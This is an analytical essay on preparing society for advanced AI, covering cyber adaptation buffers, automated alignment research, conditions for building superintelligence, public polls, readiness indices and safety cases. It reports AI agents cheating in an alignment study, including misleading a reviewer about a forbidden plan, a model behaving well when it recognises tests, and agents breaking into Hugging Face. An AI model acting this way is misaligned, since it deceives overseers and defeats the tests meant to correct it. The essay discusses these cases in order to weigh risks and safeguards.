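Leaving hard problems to an aligned superintelligence is a large bet on help that does not exist yet. Many people in the AI industry make a smaller bet that this year's AI can help society prepare for next year's. If they are right, people become ready by using AI, and a society that halted development too early would lack the experience and tools it needed for what came next.

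Some people want companies to release AI gradually, so that society learns from experience with it. Others want to build protective technologies before dangerous ones arrive. AI companies also hope AI will do much of the alignment research.

### Learning by contact

OpenAI has defended gradual release since February 2023, when Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to see what is happening and adapt. He also thought starting early would leave less overhang, the accumulated computing power that could make later progress sudden.

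OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity. Engineers and governments brought the internet's risks down "to a level society could live with" by building up encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams, rather than through any single policy or company. OpenAI thinks society will need something similar whether AI spreads slowly, as earlier technologies did, or much faster.

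The comparison supports OpenAI's argument only if the first accidents are small. In November 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Within weeks, the US Defense Department funded the first emergency response team. The worm did little harm because hospitals and power stations did not yet depend on the internet.

Exposure to AI mostly prepares people for systems like those they already use. In the same document, OpenAI describes the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do as "immense". Developers also try to keep the most dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network, away from the public, so people learn less about these abilities from gradual release than about others, even though these are the most important to prepare for.

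### Protection first

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development. He doubted that people could block a profitable technology forever, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, they could develop broad vaccines before anyone can easily engineer a virus.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in 2023. He wants people to speed up work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters that remove germs. He uses Switzerland as an example of how being easy to defend can help people govern themselves, since its mountains made it hard to conquer.

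In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who builds advanced AI blocks good uses along with bad ones and gets harder as the number of developers grows. Adaptation can be as simple as a bank phoning customers back before making large transfers, which reduces its losses to fraudsters who use cloned voices, however many there are.

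AI can also provide protection. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like, so that they can spot an attack and start containing it before any person notices.

### The adaptation buffer

All three plans work only if AI becomes useful for protection before it becomes dangerous, with enough time in between to deploy the protection. In cybersecurity, a model becomes useful and dangerous at about the same time, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. Defenders therefore get a head start only if they get the model before attackers do.

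Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called this head start an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when the best models can do something dangerous, or when experts can clearly see that they soon will be able to, and ends when the ability is widely available. Toner thinks permanent restrictions on access would fail because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. She compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, and use the time to strengthen defences.

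One way to measure the buffer is by how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January on its general index of capabilities.

The lag may be longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks, and one almost seven months older on long simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, was five months behind on the short tasks. In one long attack it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. By November, Alexander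 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had estimated that a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing.

Hospitals have failed to install a security fix even when they had about two months to do it. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, and the health service's technology agency told England's hospital trusts to install it. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days after the release and disrupted at least a third of the trusts. North American rules give large power companies 35 days to assess a new security fix and another 35 to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk.

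Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using and that had a patch available. About 8 per cent were still unpatched after a year. Hospitals and utilities are probably slower than average, since they can't easily restart a scanner or a turbine.

A new flaw takes longer, because someone first has to find it and write the fix. Suppose defenders need 30 days to find it with a new model, the software's maker takes 90 days to release a fix (the deadline Google's security researchers usually set), and half of the users install it within another 55 days. It would then take 175 days, or nearly six months, for half of the users to have the fix.

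| Protection | Time needed | Ready within 4 months? | Ready within 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of organisations install an existing fix | 55 days | Yes | Yes |
| A power company installs a fix or plans around the flaw | Up to 70 days | Yes | Yes |
| Defenders find a new flaw, and half of users install the fix | 175 days | No | Yes |
| Scientists develop a vaccine as fast as for Covid-19 | 11 months | No | No |

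Even where the answer is yes, half of the organisations in two of these rows remain exposed, and attackers can look for them. The vaccine row suggests that a buffer of a few months is far too short for biological defences unless work on them starts well before the dangerous model exists. This is why Toner's biosecurity examples include stockpiles of protective equipment and drugs that work against many pathogens. Governments can pay for both without knowing which pathogen to expect.

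### Attack and defence in 2026

Measuring the lag by average performance also overstates the protection it gives. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run of this kind cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulation did not penalise failed attempts, but the defenders of a real network might notice them.

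On 1 December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with better defences and no deliberately planted route in. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that an AI solved it the first time AISI used it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

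AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so the result does not show that AI can break into any well-defended company. But GPT-6 Astra's release began in September. If open models follow four to seven months behind, a comparable model could become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its lag figures don't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps, so the date could well be later.

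*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes what happened when an earlier level of AI ability spread. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, it warned that the fallout could be severe if abilities like the model's reached careless or hostile users. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thought the alarm was exaggerated, judges that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos's level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of harm. Late October then brought a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October".

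Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked. He still largely defends that view but is less comfortable with it, and now thinks "fine" may understate the expensive overhaul ahead. A disclosed flaw is partly good news, because somebody can now fix it. He reads reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. That seems fair as long as they keep up, but a system near its limit has little capacity left for the next model. The Jakarta Post also reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

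Defenders have some lasting advantages in software when both sides have the same tools. They can read their own source code, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. If software contains a limited number of serious flaws, AI might eventually find most of them. But attackers need only one remaining flaw, and companies keep writing new software, some of it with AI. Biology is less favourable to defenders, because every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to someone.

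### AI that does alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's phrase "AI for AI safety" means using AI labour to reduce the dangers of AI. His essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes one route, in which people control AI systems' motives and options well enough to use their labour, especially to make the next generation of AI safe.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, is encouraging about part of this. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained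 a small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and try again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does badly on any one test. A method that closes 50, 50 and 4 per cent of the gap on three tests scores about 22 per cent, although the ordinary average is 35. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

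For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents outperformed the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

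Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest between agents and people, because the people could not test their ideas and revise them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the best favours lucky ones. If all 150 were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best would still score about 5 points above average. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and larger budgets, might also have had stronger ideas. The study is stronger evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that they have better judgement than people.

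In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to what companies need, since a weaker model was improving a stronger one. But the agent was training the model to do well on the same kind of audit that produced this score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

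Monitors also caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. Most involved resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from detected cheating. They add that these agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

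### Errors nobody notices

All ten failures already had tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI are more worried about work that has no tests, such as deciding whether good behaviour in tests means that a much more capable system is safe. They call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers on such tasks removes only the mistakes that reviewers can see.

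One plan is for each generation of AI to help researchers align the next and judge whether it is secretly pursuing aims of its own. If the judgement is favourable, the new generation helps with the one after it. Even honest AI researchers could make this go wrong by producing a convincing but mistaken safety assessment.

Combining the evidence is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose five tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But if all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, that chance is at least 1 in 20. AI-generated research may share more hidden assumptions than human research, because the same model may have done all of it.

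Science usually corrects such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory showed that it was unnecessary. That mistake did little harm in the decades it lasted, but a mistaken safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

People also have to trust an AI before they can rely on its help. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people in this position to an eight-year-old choosing among adult job candidates, some of whom are manipulative. The child could still safely hire one for work that is easy to check. Likewise, people can use an AI they don't fully trust to look for software flaws, because they can test each flaw it reports, although they cannot easily tell what it left out.

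Lessons from weaker systems may also stop applying. Chen and colleagues note that some failures might appear only during work that lasts for days, so each experiment would take far longer than their half-hour runs. Alignment research could then slow down while capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, continued at the same pace. Toner similarly distinguishes between adapting to new tools in the hands of criminals, which people have long experience of doing, and adapting to machines more capable than themselves, which they have never done. She is much less hopeful about the second.

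### Defence as a reason to continue

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. He expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems. An agent trained to do harm might go further than its operator intended, and might trick or blackmail people into helping it. He thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection.

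Part of this argument supports using the models that already exist. Pachocki says there is now a "narrow window" for using the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. Hospitals could do that without anyone training a more capable model. The case for training smarter models depends on other developers training them too. If every developer stopped, defenders could keep working while the threat grew more slowly. It would still grow because, as Toner warns, better methods would make existing models more dangerous.

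Each developer can therefore point to the others as its reason to continue. Pachocki warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He calls racing forward at all costs absurd, and wants companies to strengthen alignment and monitoring while coordinating to slow down where necessary. His company sells these models, which gives him an interest in the argument, but his doubts about scaling at full speed run against that interest. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are becoming less effective, which makes it harder to know whether a defensive system is safe.

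Releasing models can speed up the race as well. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and Google announced a rival chatbot within ten weeks. A release also gives competitors outputs to train on. Both effects can shorten the buffer of time that defenders need, so releasing a model to help society adapt may leave society less time to adapt.

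### Slowing down at the right point

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" where AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety but not yet able to overpower people, given the precautions they have taken. He wants society to stay there as long as it can, which may require holding back further progress. If AI that speeds up capabilities arrives before AI that helps much with safety, the sweet spot might be short or might not exist.

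Buterin takes a similar position on restraint. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, if weaker measures such as liability rules weren't enough. He wants defensive technology to advance in the meantime. This fits Bostrom's expectation that safety work will speed up once AGI exists, since pausing just before then would give researchers less to work with.

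There is no agreed test for when AI becomes dangerous, and that point probably comes at different times for different threats. AISI's Zero Energy network shows how quickly expectations can become outdated, since its builders spent five months on a test that the next models passed. If decision-makers wait for proof that a model is too dangerous before they slow down, they may no longer have time to deploy defences.

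In the software example, finding and repairing a flaw takes 175 days, about 53 days longer than a four-month buffer. Developers of open models could cover the difference by delaying a release by eight weeks. Alternatively, forecasters could warn defenders eight weeks earlier, or software makers could cut their repair time from 90 days to 37. None of these would be enough if the AI that searched for flaws deliberately left some out.

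## How anyone could tell that a society is ready

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, the best-known attempt to set out what must be true before anyone builds superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories.

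Nobody could check either condition as it stands. Mowshowitz describes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* how this divided readers. The policy writer Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a plain "never", but could not see how research would continue under "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of a campaign, but enforcing a ban requires definitions. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 had to set an age limit, and barred most textile mills from employing children under nine.

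### A consensus of whom, about what

An inspector would first have to know which systems the ban covers. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets the threshold at "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but negotiated badly might be banned under the press release's definition but not the preamble's.

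The Statement also asks for agreement that developers "will" build superintelligence safely, which is a stronger claim than that they can. Machine-learning researchers can judge whether a safe system is possible, but whether a particular company will build one also depends on its deadlines, its inspectors and its security against theft. The experts would therefore have to include people who study security and organisations.

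"Safely" needs a number too. US nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one accident that damages a reactor's core in every 10,000 years of operation. And a simple headcount of experts can hide a large risk. Suppose 90 out of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the other ten put it at 20 per cent. Nine in ten agree that the risk is tiny, but the average estimate is

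0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%,

about 21 times what the majority believes. Averaging may not be the right response either, since the ten might simply be wrong. But somebody should have to show where they went wrong before the vote counts as a consensus.

To make readiness checkable, a society might ask 200 specialists, most with no financial stake in AI companies, to examine a named system and its safeguards. At least 180 would have to judge that the system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping human control in a year of use, and they would have to publish and answer the others' objections. These figures are invented, and others might be better, but anyone could tell whether a panel had met them.

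Experts are far from such agreement. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026, and almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced development. About 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 per cent expected it to be bad. About 6 per cent believed that superintelligence already exists, which would mean it is too late to prohibit it. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

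In a larger survey, published in January 2024, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had written AI papers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to how the survey framed its questions and to its funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

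Some of the disagreement is about future systems more than present ones. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as calling the risk from present models low, though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Members of a panel that assessed one named system at a time might therefore agree more often than surveys about AI in general suggest.

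### What the polls asked

The institute released a poll with the Statement and summarised the result as 64 per cent against 5. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the polling firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that its proponents expect enormous benefits and that its critics warn of extreme risks. The firm then asked them how superhuman AI should be developed.

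| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Answers the firm classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

The split between the first two rows comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. The last row comes from the institute's own *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which describes it as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But people who chose "normal business processes" were also content to let companies proceed, so a fairer comparison is 64 per cent against 16, which is still four to one.

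The table also suggests how much support superintelligence could get if the first condition were met. Adding the 34 per cent who said confirmation of safety would change their answer to the 16 per cent already in favour would bring support to half the country. Winning over everyone with an ambiguous answer would raise it to two thirds. Good enough evidence of safety might therefore produce "strong public buy-in" if that meant 60 per cent, but reaching 75 per cent would require some of the people who said "never" to change their minds.

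Public caution predates the incidents of 2026. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63 per cent of voters surveyed in September 2023 said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Support for particular policies depends much more on the question asked. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent of likely voters surveyed by Data for Progress in September 2026 supported the bill from Sanders and Casar, and 25 per cent opposed it. In a poll for Politico the same month, Public First asked 2,064 US adults whether to pause AI development to reduce risks or continue it for the benefits. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 per cent chose the pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent didn't know.

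A voter who liked the bill's pause but not its ban on superintelligence had to accept or reject both. Politico's question gave people a reason to continue and let them say they were unsure. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, though most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly.

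Estimates of the public's fear of extinction vary in the same way, but two polls mostly agree once answers of "moderate" risk are set aside. In Politico's poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 37 per cent who thought the risk significant or destruction almost certain. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 33 per cent saw a high risk.

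### Whether a poll is consent

Answering a poll is not the same as giving consent. A patient who tells a pollster that he approves of heart surgery has not agreed to undergo it. To consent, he needs information about the particular operation, a chance to ask questions, and a surgeon who will respect a refusal. Respondents in Bryson Gillette's poll read a few sentences about a system that nobody had built, and no company had to act on their answers.

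People also agree with proposals that conflict. Bryson Gillette found that 52 per cent of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

A citizens' assembly followed by a referendum comes closer to consent. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 chosen citizens spent several months in 2016 and 2017 hearing evidence about abortion, then recommended changing the constitution. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters approved the change. For superintelligence, an assembly could question developers and their critics about a specific system before the public voted on it.

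American voters have so far had nothing like this. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections and reports that about 33 restrictive ones passed. But he notes that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so these results are weak evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

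Rivalry between countries makes even a real vote hard to interpret. Someone might dislike superintelligence and still vote for it for fear that China would otherwise build it first. That vote would be a choice of the lesser evil, which is weaker than buy-in. Organisers could find out how common this is by also asking people how they would vote if every other country agreed to hold back. If approval were much lower on that question, that would be a reason to negotiate with rivals rather than to build. The second condition might then require 60 per cent approval on both questions, after a citizens' assembly had published its findings.

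### When the answers conflict

The Statement requires both conditions, so the public could refuse a system that experts thought safe. Austrians did something similar in a referendum in November 1978. The government and the electricity industry wanted to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but voters rejected it by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, and the station never produced any electricity.

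There are good reasons to let such a refusal stand for superintelligence. The public would bear the risk, and voters can reverse a refusal later but may not be able to reverse a launch. If people refused because of a factual mistake, experts could explain it and ask for another vote. However, some people would die before that vote, which is Bostrom's complaint about delay. A rule could give weight to both sides by letting a refusal stand for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and then requiring another public vote.

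The opposite conflict may be more likely. A company could win over the public with promises of cures and income, perhaps in a campaign written by its own AI, while experts were still divided. The first condition would block the launch only if the panel could resist public pressure to go ahead.

A vote in one country would also leave out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even if every American agreed to a launch, the other 96 per cent would share the danger without having been asked. Politico's poll covered five other countries, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in the UK. But the six countries together have about 8 per cent of the world's people.

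GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly American and British surveys, warns against generalising from them. In AP-NORC's American poll, for example, the young were more worried than the old, but a Russian poll found the reverse. Naked Science and Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults in November 2026, and 59 per cent thought fears of losing control of AI were justified, including 68 per cent of people over 60 and 49 per cent of those under 30.

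International law has a partial answer for ordinary dangers. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a member state planning a project that could seriously harm its neighbours' environment, such as a nuclear power station, must notify and consult them but does not need their consent. Consultation seems too weak for a risk of extinction, but giving every government a veto would let any one of them block the project forever or sell its agreement. A compromise might require approval from countries that contain most of the world's population and guarantee the rest a share of the benefits. Americans are divided even on the first step of coordinating AI regulation with other countries. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 51 per cent of voters wanted to do so and 49 per cent wanted the United States to act independently.

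### Scoring countries and companies

Some researchers try to measure readiness without asking the public. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on how well they could respond if AI systems might be able to feel pleasure or suffering, which is one part of readiness. Policy and the preparedness of professions such as medicine and law each make up 20 per cent of the score. Institutions, research, public discussion and the ability to adapt each make up 15 per cent.

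Rost and his colleagues at the Harder Problem Project wrote a scoring guide and had leading language models apply it to each jurisdiction. They then revised the scores over several rounds with advisers. AI systems therefore helped judge how ready people are to consider the interests of AI systems. Rost plans to have several people score the countries without seeing one another's results, but has not yet done so.

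The UK came first with 49 out of 100, followed by the European Union with 46.75 and the United States with 45.25. Turkey came last with 14.25. No jurisdiction reached 60, where Rost's "moderately prepared" band begins. On average, jurisdictions scored highest on research, at about 50, and lowest on professional readiness, at about 17, so a country may have scientists who study machine consciousness but few doctors or lawyers who would know what to do about it.

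First place means little, because repeated scoring gave the UK between 42.5 and 50.4 and the United States between 38.5 and 50.3. Rost accepts that only the broad bands are reliable. At least one published figure is also odd. Sweden's category scores average about 33, but its listed total is 36.25, which is enough to shift its rank by roughly five places.

Because the index uses an ordinary average, the UK's score of 75 for ability to adapt makes up for its 20 for professions. Rost also tried a geometric average, which penalises such imbalances. That hardly changed the rankings, although it would take about five points off the UK's score. If a country were only as ready as its weakest category, the UK would score 20, and the United States and France would share first place with 25. Rost quotes the statistician Andrea Saltelli's warning that such indices can be "constructed to tell any story".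 His checks show that the ranking stays much the same under most changes in the weights, but they don't show that a country with a high score would respond well.

For the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts assessed eight AI companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman systems.

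Seven months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence against the grades, because OpenAI has more dangerous systems to control than most of the other graded companies, and because it published an account of the break-in. A less open company might have had a similar accident that nobody heard about. The graders also rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a good grade partly reflects openness. They can't easily find out whether a company would follow its published plan if that meant losing customers.

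### An index that met a pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic tested one preparedness index, the Global Health Security Index. Two American non-profits and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, scoring 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, followed by the UK (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3). New Zealand came 35th with 54.

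Covid-19 appeared about two months later. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported more than 800,000 deaths from it and New Zealand about 50. The US population is about 65 times larger, which accounts for only a small part of the gap.

Researchers disagree about whether the index failed. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well rich countries responded in the first months. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' scores and how quickly they detected the disease or how many people died. But countries with better laboratories count more of their Covid deaths, and countries with better health care tend to have more old people, who are most at risk. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated deaths above the normal level, whether or not governments had attributed them to Covid, and adjusted for age. By this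 measure, countries with higher scores did better on average, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

Age and undercounting may not explain everything. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* also tried to correct for them across 177 countries and found no meaningful link between the index and infections or deaths per infection. Countries where people trusted their government and one another did best at preventing infections.

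Averaging was part of the problem in the American case. The United States ranked 175th for access to health care, but its laboratories and emergency plans outweighed this in the total. The index also measured what countries had, while the outcome depended partly on how their leaders used it. A score for AI readiness could have both problems. For instance, a country might have a well-equipped testing institute but a government that ignored its results.

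Drills would test readiness more directly than reviewing documents would. A regulator could time how long hospitals take to install an urgent fix, or give a court a mock case about an unlawful automated decision and see whether it suspends the decision within days. Anyone who publishes a readiness score could also use it to predict which countries will do best in the next drill, so that the score is tested before a real emergency.

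### What passing a test shows

Tests of the AI system itself are the most direct evidence for the Statement's first condition. Bostrom adds them to his model of when to launch. In the model, developers consider it equally likely that a newly built AGI has a 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times in five.

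Before any tests, the expected risk is 50 per cent, the average of the seven. Each pass makes the lower levels more likely. If the system's real risk *r* stays the same between tests, the expected risk after *n* passes in a row is

Σ *r*(1 − *r*)^*n* / Σ (1 − *r*)^*n*,

where both sums run over the seven levels. After one pass, this is 0.685/3.5, or about 20 per cent. The table shows how likely the different levels are after further passes.

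| Passes in a row | Risk is 1% or 5% | Risk is 20% | Risk is 50% | Risk is 80% or more | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 14% | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 14% | 7% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 23% | 9% | 2% | 12% |
| 3 | 74% | 21% | 5% | under 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 93% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | 4% |

The early tests are the most useful because they quickly rule out terrible systems. If a system fails the first test, its expected risk jumps to about 80 per cent. Bostrom notes that the tests are much worse at telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A system has a 0.9 chance of passing each test at the lower risk and a 0.8 chance at the higher, so it would take 20 passes in a row before the lower risk became ten times as likely as the higher one, if both were equally likely at the start.

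These tests could never satisfy the imagined panel. The expected risk can't fall below 1 per cent, because the developers did not consider anything lower at the start. Even if they had, they would need about 30,000 passes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000.

The calculation is also valid only if the system behaves in tests as it would in use. Suppose that a dangerous system recognises half of its tests, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly did, and always behaves well in those. It then fails half as often, and the expected risk after three passes is 24 per cent instead of 9. If it recognised every test, the estimate would stay at 50 per cent however many it passed.

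In Bostrom's full model, researchers reduce the risk by improving the system between tests, and they run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another 20 per cent. At the rates of progress he assumes, the first reduction takes about ten weeks and the second is complete after about seven months, so the evidence arrives slowly. The best plan is to make the launch date depend on the results, launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it fails. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a test goes badly.

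### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries use safety cases as well as repeated tests to show that a risk is very small. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator decides whether to accept it.

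In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- The system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
- Outside controls would stop it if it tried.
- It would behave well even if nothing stopped it.
- Other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

Developers have found the first argument easiest to make for weak models, but nobody could make it for a superintelligence. The other arguments depend on monitoring, alignment and trustworthy AI advisers, all of which are still uncertain.

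Suppose a hospital's case for using an AI needs four claims to be true: the AI can't leave the hospital's network, it respects limits on doses, staff would notice if it misused records, and nobody can steal its weights. If each claim is independently 95 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81 per cent. Reviewers can see which of the claims needs more work, whereas from a test result they mostly learn that something went right or wrong.

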